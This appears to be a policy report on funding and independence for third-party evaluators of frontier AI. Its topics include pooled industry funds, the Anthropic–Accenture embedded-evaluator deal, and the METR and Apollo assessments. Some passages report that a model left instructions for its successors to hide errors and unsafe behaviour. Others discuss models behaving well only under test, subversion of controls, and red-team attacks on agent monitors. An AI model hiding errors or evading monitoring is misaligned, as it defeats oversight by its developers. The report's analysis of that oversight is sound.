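Koivula and Tlaie suggest tying contributions to capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. As an example, they propose a rate of 0.05 per cent:

annual contribution = 0.0005 × annual capital expenditure on general-purpose AI

They put the top companies' capital expenditure at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The table also shows how many CAISI employees each contribution would fund, using IFP's figure of about $457,000 per person.

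| Capital expenditure | Contribution at 0.05 per cent | Equivalent CAISI staff |
|---|---|---|
| $19 billion | $9.5 million | 21 |
| $50 billion | $25 million | 55 |
| $100 billion | $50 million | 109 |

The fund's size depends on which developers join. If two members spent $100 billion each and four spent $19 billion each, it would collect $138 million a year.

The fund would need to define capital expenditure on general-purpose AI before it could bill developers. A cloud company may use the same data centre to train a frontier model one month and host shopping websites the next. Renting causes a bigger problem, because rent is normally a running cost, not capital expenditure. A developer that spent $1 billion on its own equipment and $10 billion on renting computing power would pay $500,000 if the fund excluded rent and $5.5 million if the fund included it.

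Koivula and Tlaie like the formula because the fund would grow automatically with AI development. But companies also build data centres to serve more customers with already-tested models, so the fund would grow even without new models to test. It would also shrink in a downturn, even if developers kept releasing models at the same pace. Stein and colleagues' revenue formula for public staffing has the same weakness.

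To support the rate, Koivula and Tlaie say that $10 million to $50 million is comparable to the average audit fee of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They don't give the average, and the range is wide enough to fit many possible averages. A fee in this range also doesn't guarantee a good audit, as shown by the $25 million Enron paid Arthur Andersen for auditing.

The comparison is useful evidence that large companies can afford the contribution, but much weaker evidence that it would pay for enough testing, because a financial auditor's fee reflects the hours needed to check a set of accounts under established standards. Experts consulted by Stein and colleagues gave a range of cost estimates for a full model evaluation. A $9.5 million contribution would pay for about five evaluations at the low end of that range, but little more than half of one at the high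 end.

### The fund that developers already have

Developers have pooled money for AI safety before. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors such as the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. $10 million spread over the three years to October 2026 is about $3.3 million a year, roughly a third of what one company at the bottom of Koivula and Tlaie's range would pay.

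The fund has made two rounds of grants, starting in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, describes the second round, which gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations chosen from over 100 proposals, an average of about $455,000 each. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that look for scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund also supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio later used on GPT-5.5.

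Developers' pooled money has already paid for a test that outsiders use on developers' models. But the AI Safety Fund's grants support research and test development. They haven't involved the harder job of choosing who assesses a contributor's unreleased model and paying for a report that the contributor may dislike.

The fund's administration has also become less independent. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, as the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum, whose members are frontier developers, took over. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent. A common fund for assessments would need to choose a replacement administrator in advance, or its contributors could end up running it.

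The Forum plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on narrowly defined research projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The fund is a small, partly spent grant programme with no formula for further contributions.

### Support for pooled funding in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, recommended that governments either fund evaluators themselves or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators would be financially independent of any one developer (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Advanced AI Framework* also recommends that the law require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The rule would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

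Anthropic says safeguards for evaluators' independence could include a "common industry fund." It doesn't propose how much developers would pay or who would run the fund, and developers would still engage their own evaluators under its main requirement. To discourage developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also thinks a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would make a common fund less necessary.

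In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there was still no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic still favours pooled or government funding in the long term but will pay Accenture directly in the meantime.

Ten days later the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and distribute money from an industry fee. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, so government should oversee private auditors instead of having agencies do the testing. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same influence as CAISI, since an administration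 could pressure the officials who assign auditors.

No developer appears to have created or pledged money to a common fund for third-party testing by early December 2026. The White House accord of 29 September left open how companies would fund their outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators haven't made pooled funding a condition of their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes evaluators taking payments that depend on their findings or having other significant business with the developer. A flat fee from the developer would meet both conditions.

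### A trial with pollution auditors in India

The strongest test of separating auditors from the companies they audit is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

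The system already had rules against cheating. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and some auditors were apparently inventing readings. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

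The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to a new system. The other 240 continued as before.

| Feature | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None used to supervise auditors | 20 per cent of readings, without warning |
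| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditor's measurements, testing the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also made secret repeat measurements at factories in the old system, which let them compare honesty in the two groups.

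Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, which would leave about 6 per cent. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

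Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely readings vary between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit.

### What the trial can show about AI

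The trial is good evidence for changing auditors' incentives but weaker evidence for a common fund. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, who paid them, how much they were paid and how their work was checked all at once, so they couldn't measure the effect of each change. They did find non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also expected each change to depend on the others. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Repeat measurements wouldn't do much if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

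Koivula and Tlaie's fund would take over choosing and paying assessors. Their proposal doesn't include random assignment, surprise repeat tests or payments for accuracy, which are some of the features that may have made the Gujarat system work. They do recommend rotation and accreditation, but Gujarat already had similar rules when its audits were unreliable.

The trial also didn't test whether an industry would pay for checks on itself. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so no factory could refuse to contribute or threaten to leave. If the factories had paid a levy, the largest might have pressed for weaker checks, and the trial can't show whether the system would have withstood that pressure.

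AI tests are also harder to check than pollution readings. A second team could put SecureBio's virology questions to the same model and compare scores. But it would have more trouble checking a judgement about whether a developer's controls would stop a rogue agent, because two honest experts might disagree. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then encourage them to guess what the checker will say. It would be safer to repeat the standardised tests and have a second team review the reasoning behind the other judgements.

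A fund that bought 50 AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would need another $10 million a year to repeat one in five in full. It would also need enough evaluators to choose from when assigning audits. In Gujarat, 34 audit firms worked on the sampled factories in the second year, but only one or two organisations may be able to run a given biology test on an AI model.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment that the researchers ran alongside the first. It roughly doubled government inspections at some factories, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers thought penalties were too many steps removed from an inspection for factories to respond. American AI developers face even less pressure, since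 no federal law requires them to act on CAISI's findings. Hiring more testers may therefore achieve little unless someone can penalise a developer for a bad result.

### Free riding and influence over the fund

If the fund is voluntary, each developer has a reason to let others pay. Suppose six developers each gain 40 cents from every dollar spent on testing, because customers and regulators trust the industry more. The dollar is worth $2.40 to the group, but whoever pays it gets back only 40 cents, so each would prefer the other five to contribute. Testing only members' models would weaken this incentive, since a developer outside the fund couldn't advertise a good result. But a developer that expected a bad result could then avoid being tested, as well as paying, by staying out of the fund.

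Koivula and Tlaie find TÜV, Germany's technical inspection system, an encouraging precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV. However, a boiler owner who skipped inspections risked his own premises and workers, while most people a dangerous AI model could harm have no connection to its developer.

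A compulsory levy is the most direct way to prevent free riding. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework could determine who pays, although Anthropic wrote them to decide which companies need testing. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse relies on an opt-in fee, so, like a voluntary fund, it allows free riding unless Congress makes joining worthwhile. A national levy would still miss developers that operate entirely abroad.

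Large contributors could influence a fund even if they don't choose the assessors. In the earlier example with six members, the two largest pay 72 per cent of the $138 million. If one of them left, the fund would lose $50 million and might have to cancel contracts with several evaluators. That risk could make the administrator reluctant to send a tough assessor to that company. To reduce the pressure, members could commit their contributions several years ahead and the fund could build up a reserve. Contributors also shouldn't control the board that selects assessors.

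Adding philanthropic money wouldn't necessarily dilute the industry's influence. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. Still, the share from Anthropic employees is more than twice the 10 to 15 per cent that other industries commonly treat as the limit for one client. A common fund that accepted donations would need to know where the donors' wealth came from.

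Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the ties go beyond money. He points out that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and that the same people recur on their boards. Some of these people have also worked at AI companies. Overlapping careers are hard to avoid in a field this small and don't show that anyone has softened a finding. But randomly assigning evaluators does less for independence if they share donors and board members, so the fund would have to recruit from outside this group, such as from universities or cybersecurity firms.

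### Competition law and the contribution rate

AI developers are rivals, so competition law could restrict how they run a fund together. If they jointly capped what they would pay evaluators, they could be acting as a buyers' cartel. Sharing release dates or unpublished test results through the fund could help them coordinate their launches. Smaller rivals might also complain if the members' rules kept smaller firms from getting a recognised assessment. An independent administrator, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, could keep confidential information away from competitors and negotiate with evaluators itself. Clear legal authority for the fund would offer more protection, especially if every developer had to use the fund.

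Whoever sets the rate will also determine how much testing happens. Developers have an interest in a low rate, and the nonprofit running the fund would gain from a high one. A legislature or regulator would be a better choice, provided it started from a plan for testing and worked backwards:

contribution rate = annual cost of the testing plan ÷ contributors' total capital expenditure

The six companies in the example spend a combined $276 billion. Paying 0.03 per cent of that into the fund would raise $84 million a year, the amount IFP wants for CAISI. If their spending fell by half, the rate would have to double to pay for the same work. The quarterly reports on auditing capacity that Brundage and his co-authors recommend would help in deciding when to raise the rate, since raising it faster than evaluators can train staff would mostly push up evaluators' fees.

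## Anthropic and Accenture's plan to invest at least $1 billion each

Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle, but on 18 September 2026 it announced a joint investment with the consultancy Accenture, whose employees would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years. Spread evenly, each company's share would be at least $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

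### What the companies agreed

Accenture has about 799,000 employees and had revenue of roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says the work will include evaluating and red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developer intended.

The evaluators' employee-like access will let them watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question the staff involved. An outsider who gets a nearly finished model for a week, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, can report what information the model can provide about viruses. An evaluator inside the company could also notice that managers had overruled a safety team, or that a training run had gone wrong months before release.

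The two companies describe the team's job differently. Accenture says its evaluators will "work alongside Anthropic's internal teams", and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, speaks of joining forces with Anthropic. Anthropic says the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and give the public a better account of the risks. Helping to improve a safeguard is useful, but it isn't independent testing, and a team that does both may end up testing safeguards it helped improve. Neither company has said how the team will divide its time between the two.

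The agreement is non-exclusive: Anthropic will appoint other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture therefore has a reason to build a larger team than Anthropic needs, but it may not be able to move people freely between clients. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* describes talks about protecting trade secrets, including a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, Accenture would need 60 people to place 20 at each of three developers, even if each team were busy only half the time.

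### What the $1 billion promises

Each company wrote that it "expects" to invest, which is weaker than a commitment. In the legal notice at the end of its press release, Accenture lists "expects" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, and warns that such statements are neither guarantees nor promises. Listed companies routinely publish these notices, so this one isn't a sign of bad faith. But Accenture could invest $300 million without breaking any public promise, and neither company has published a contract that obliges it to spend anything.

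The statements also differ on what the money is for. Anthropic refers to "building capacity in this area", which in context means the independent evaluation of frontier AI. Accenture's press release describes the investment as "in AI safety" and, in the line under its headline, "in building AI safely". Accenture's broader wordings could cover Anthropic's research on its own models, which adds nothing to outside testing. Neither company has published rules for which spending counts, so the middle columns of this table are inferred from the wording.

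| Possible use of the money | "Building capacity in this area" | "AI safety" | Effect on independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and employing new evaluators at Faculty | Counts | Counts | More testers |
| Computing power for Faculty's tests | Counts | Counts | Longer or more frequent tests |
| Buying an existing evaluation firm | Probably counts | Probably counts | Few extra testers at first |
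| Free use of Claude, valued at list price | Unclear | Unclear | Cheaper tests, but no extra testers |
| Anthropic's own safety research | Doesn't count | Counts | None directly |

Accenture has a precedent for counting acquisitions as investment. It began a $3 billion AI investment programme in June 2023, and eWEEK's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) describes the purchase of Faculty as the programme's culmination. If Accenture spent the new money the same way, much of it could go to the former owners of a company whose staff were already testing models.

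The two companies' investments may also overlap. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and neither company has said whether those payments count towards Anthropic's $1 billion. Suppose Anthropic pays Accenture $100 million in a year and Accenture spends all of it on evaluators and computing. If both companies count the money, they can report $200 million of investment for $100 million of testing. Over five years, a complete overlap would reduce the apparent $2 billion to $1 billion.

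Accenture presumably also expects to earn back its investment by selling evaluations. If developers stopped buying them, it could move the staff to ordinary consulting. A government institute can lose its budget too, but Accenture could reassign its evaluators more easily because it has about 9,000 other clients.

Each company may invest less than the average of $200 million a year at first, because new teams take time to build. Either could invest $50 million in the first year, then $100 million, $150 million, $300 million and $400 million, and still reach $1 billion. On that schedule, it would invest 70 per cent of the money in the last two years, after September 2029.

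As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published how much of the money would go to staff, training, computing or research. Accenture's press release mentions "a dedicated team" but doesn't give its size. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic planned to provide further details as the evaluation work began and more evaluators joined. Even a first-year budget would help a great deal, especially if it listed Anthropic's fees separately from Accenture's own spending.

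### Faculty's capacity to test frontier models

Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the price. METR had at most about 50 staff at the time, so Faculty looks like a very large addition to the field.

However, most of Faculty's business isn't frontier testing. Since its founding in 2014, it has worked for governments and for clients in defence, health care and infrastructure. It built the Early Warning System that Britain's National Health Service used during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also sells a product called Frontier, which, despite its name, combines a company's business data. Neither Faculty nor Accenture appears to have said how many of the 400 staff test frontier models. If one in ten did, Faculty would have 40 testers,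 about as many people as work at METR.

Faculty has relevant experience. Accenture says Faculty has tested and evaluated models for some of the leading AI laboratories, and eWEEK names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies it has worked with on safety. But neither description includes how many assessments Faculty has completed, how long they took or whether a developer changed a model as a result. Without the kind of detail that SecureBio published about GPT-5.5, an outsider can't tell whether Faculty's past assessments were light or deep.

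Accenture could expand Faculty with project managers and document reviewers from its own workforce, and its engineers could learn to run existing automated tests fairly quickly. Specialists such as virologists are much harder to find. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that the evaluation field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. If Faculty hired experienced testers away from those organisations by offering higher salaries, it would grow without increasing the field's total capacity. The investment would add more capacity if Accenture used it to train newcomers, but many of them wouldn't be ready to lead assessments in the first year or two.

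The latest public news of the partnership is in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The update lists Accenture among the evaluators the company is working with. It announces that a team from METR has started to receive employee-like access but doesn't say the same of Accenture's team. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced a start date for Accenture's embedded work, any hiring for it, or any results. The work may have begun without an announcement, but there is no public evidence that the investment has added any testers yet.

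### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's main commercial partners. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. That is 75 times as many people as Faculty employed. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment.

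The partnership also includes joint products for banks, health companies and public bodies. The companies planned to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture to design more of them. Accenture's April list of company announcements also includes a joint effort to help organisations use AI in their cybersecurity operations (Accenture, 2026).

These ties could affect an evaluation even if nobody ordered a change to the report. If Faculty found that a new Claude model was better at breaking into computer networks than Anthropic believed, Anthropic might delay the model or restrict what customers can do with it, and Accenture's consultants would have less to sell. Faculty's managers would know this when deciding how firmly to word an uncertain finding. Warner, Faculty's chief executive, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

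Accenture also has reasons to want an honest evaluation. If a system it built on Claude leaked a bank's records, the bank would blame Accenture as well as Anthropic. Accenture therefore has a strong interest in finding faults its clients would notice, but a weaker one in finding out whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims wouldn't be its clients.

Accenture also depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator might. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If it fell out with Anthropic, it could sell OpenAI's products to some clients instead. Constellation Research argues that both developers need partners like Accenture because businesses struggle to put AI into use. Anthropic would therefore lose something by ending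 the relationship over a critical report. But the OpenAI partnership would create the same conflict of interest if Accenture evaluated OpenAI.

### The researchers' conditions for independence

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions on ownership, other business and payment. Reuters reports that the letter had more than 200 signatures by October and that it also demands broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. The table compares these conditions with what is public about Accenture.

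| Condition | Public evidence about Accenture | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers don't own or govern the evaluator | Accenture is a listed company | Apparently met |
| The evaluator has no other significant business with them | Joint products, a joint business group and training for 30,000 staff | Not met |
| Payment doesn't depend on the findings | Anthropic pays directly, on unpublished terms | Unknown |
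| The evaluator has broad access | Access comparable to an employee's | Promised |
| The evaluator controls its findings | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new evaluators | Doubtful |
| The evaluator has protection from retaliation | No published terms | Unknown |

The passage that AFP quotes doesn't define "significant" business, but a business group with its own teams and a training programme for 30,000 people would count on almost any reading, even if Claude is a small part of Accenture's income. If Anthropic paid Accenture $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue, far below the usual limit of 10 to 15 per cent from one client. But the letter has a separate condition for other business because an evaluator can have a lot to lose without being close to bankruptcy.

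The fee limit would also give a different result if applied to Faculty alone. A payment of $200 million a year would equal $500,000 for each of its 400 employees, and might well exceed all its other income. The people writing the report could then depend heavily on one client, even though the payment was a very small share of their parent company's income.

Anthropic's own test of independence is easier for Accenture to pass. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture didn't say in its press release whether it holds any Anthropic shares. With $70 billion in revenue, Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, but its operational dependence is less clear because its developers use Claude Code. Anthropic's test is useful for ruling out evaluators that couldn't survive without Anthropic, but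 the letter's test would also rule out an evaluator that could survive but would rather keep selling Claude.

Control over publication could matter as much as money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate.

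Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which rule applies to Accenture. Faculty has worked with Anthropic on safety before, but Accenture's embedded role is new. If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new evaluator, the company being tested would choose the tester, pay it and approve its reports.

Reuters reports that another measure under discussion is to have the developers' employees observe the embedded teams as they work. This could weaken the access that makes embedding worthwhile, because an engineer who wanted to tell an evaluator about a skipped safety check would probably be less open with a colleague watching. An observer could protect confidential files, but evaluators would still need a way to speak to staff in private.

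### Anthropic's replies

When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to the original press releases, neither of which mentioned it. But Anthropic has given three reasons for its general approach that are relevant to the objection.

It says the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better funding system. This is a reasonable defence of paying an evaluator directly, since waiting for a common fund could leave Anthropic's models without any embedded evaluators for years. But urgency doesn't explain why the paid evaluator should also sell Claude. Anthropic could have paid a firm with no such business, or asked Accenture to keep Faculty's staff, bonuses and managers separate from its Claude sales. It may have asked for this separation, but neither company has announced one.

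Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies. That is a good reason to accept evaluators who used to work for a developer, if they disclose it, but it is a weak defence of Accenture's Claude business, because a company can assess a model without selling it.

Anthropic also plans to use several evaluators. Besides Accenture, it is working with METR and SecureBio and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators would make a problem less likely to stay hidden because one of them was lenient, but only if their work overlaps. If SecureBio covers biology and only Accenture tests the safeguards against cyberattacks, no other evaluator will have results that could contradict Accenture's on cyberattacks. Anthropic could occasionally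 give two evaluators the same question and publish both answers.

Even with several evaluators, Anthropic still decides which ones get access. ITPro reports that it left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time with its Mythos 5.1 model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, AFP reports. His warning could also apply to Accenture if it becomes the main evaluator at several developers, because a weakness in its methods could then go unnoticed at all of them.

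ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* describes Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture as an interim measure, since Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying this openly, but it hasn't set a date for ending the payments. The planned investment runs until 2031, so the payments could continue until then.

Pooled funding would also solve only part of the problem. If a common fund paid Faculty's fees, Anthropic would no longer pay for its own evaluation, but Accenture would still have thousands of consultants helping clients use Claude. To meet the letter's condition on other business, the fund would have to assign Anthropic a different evaluator, or Accenture would have to separate Faculty from the rest of the company.

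## Small evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By early December 2026 Accenture hadn't announced when its evaluators would start work inside Anthropic, but two much smaller organisations had published terms for similar work. METR has had six people inside Anthropic since October, and Apollo Research is to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Their terms show how much skilled labour a deep assessment takes and how much its value depends on what the developer lets evaluators see.

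### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers should therefore be able to ask an engineer why a training run went wrong and check the answer against internal records.

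The team studies Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. But it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how people misuse Claude. The exclusion of privileged information could matter most after an accident. If Anthropic's lawyers ran the internal inquiry, METR might not see what they found.

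Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. It has also said its report will describe the limits on its scope and access. By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR calls these external reviews, so they may not draw on the embedded team's access.

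METR pays for this work from donations and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. METR is alone in the top tier, which Anthropic compares to the way regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal powers and works at Anthropic by invitation.

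### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will study a different subject, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work secretly against its developer's intentions.

OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Tests on a finished model can miss such behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could behave well then and differently after release. Outside evaluators would therefore need to examine more than the model's answers.

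Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To check the first claim, Apollo needs to know what the model did during training and what earned it a reward. If a model hid mistakes in its code thousands of times and still received full reward, Apollo could find that pattern in the training records. An evaluator who saw only the final model could at best find the pattern's effects. OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with the available reasoning and rewards, and access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. These terms come from UA.News'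 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, another summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others.

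Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. OpenAI will supply the computing power for the tests. Neither organisation appears to have said who pays for the six people's time.

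METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, in addition to its work at Anthropic. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. The other would test OpenAI's monitoring of its models, but the two organisations have reached only a preliminary agreement on it.

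Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training and look for gaps. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it adds less to independent testing than the other three assessments do.

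### How much labour a deep assessment uses

METR's earlier work inside developers was much smaller. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

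| Assessment | People | Length | Working time, if full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.7 person-months |
| METR and Redwood's attacks on OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | 1.4 person-months |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 24 person-months |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | No published end date | 72 person-months a year |

Apollo's pilot would use about 17 times as much labour as the exercise at OpenAI. Brundage and his co-authors suggest a minimum of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, which at AVERI's costs would buy 26 person-months, close to the labour in Apollo's pilot. But an AAL-2 audit is meant to cover several of a developer's important systems, while Apollo will use the time on four claims about one kind of misbehaviour and won't check whether the same models could help with a biological weapon.

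Developers' staff also have to put in time, which doesn't appear in any evaluator's budget. OpenAI had the METR and Redwood researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic once said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own side. A developer with ten embedded teams would need many of its engineers to explain its systems to them.

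### METR's money and staff

METR has enough money for work on this scale. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions (99.7 per cent of its revenue) and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The filing shows no income from services, which fits METR's statement that it doesn't charge companies for assessments.

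Part of the 2024 income probably came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organisation TED. That October, the group committed about $38 million to a joint programme between METR and the research organisation RAND, according to RAND (2024). METR calls the Audacious Project its first source of institutional-scale funding.

On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It plans to use the money to study what AI agents can do on their own, track whether AI is speeding up its own development, evaluate monitoring systems and investigate incidents, among other work. CNBC (2026) compares the $71 million with the $13.6 million from 2024, but the earlier figure is contributions recorded in one year, while the commitments are promises that donors may pay over several years. If they paid over four years, for example,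 the average would be just under $18 million a year, about 30 per cent more than in 2024. Even so, $71 million would cover more than eight years of spending at the 2024 rate.

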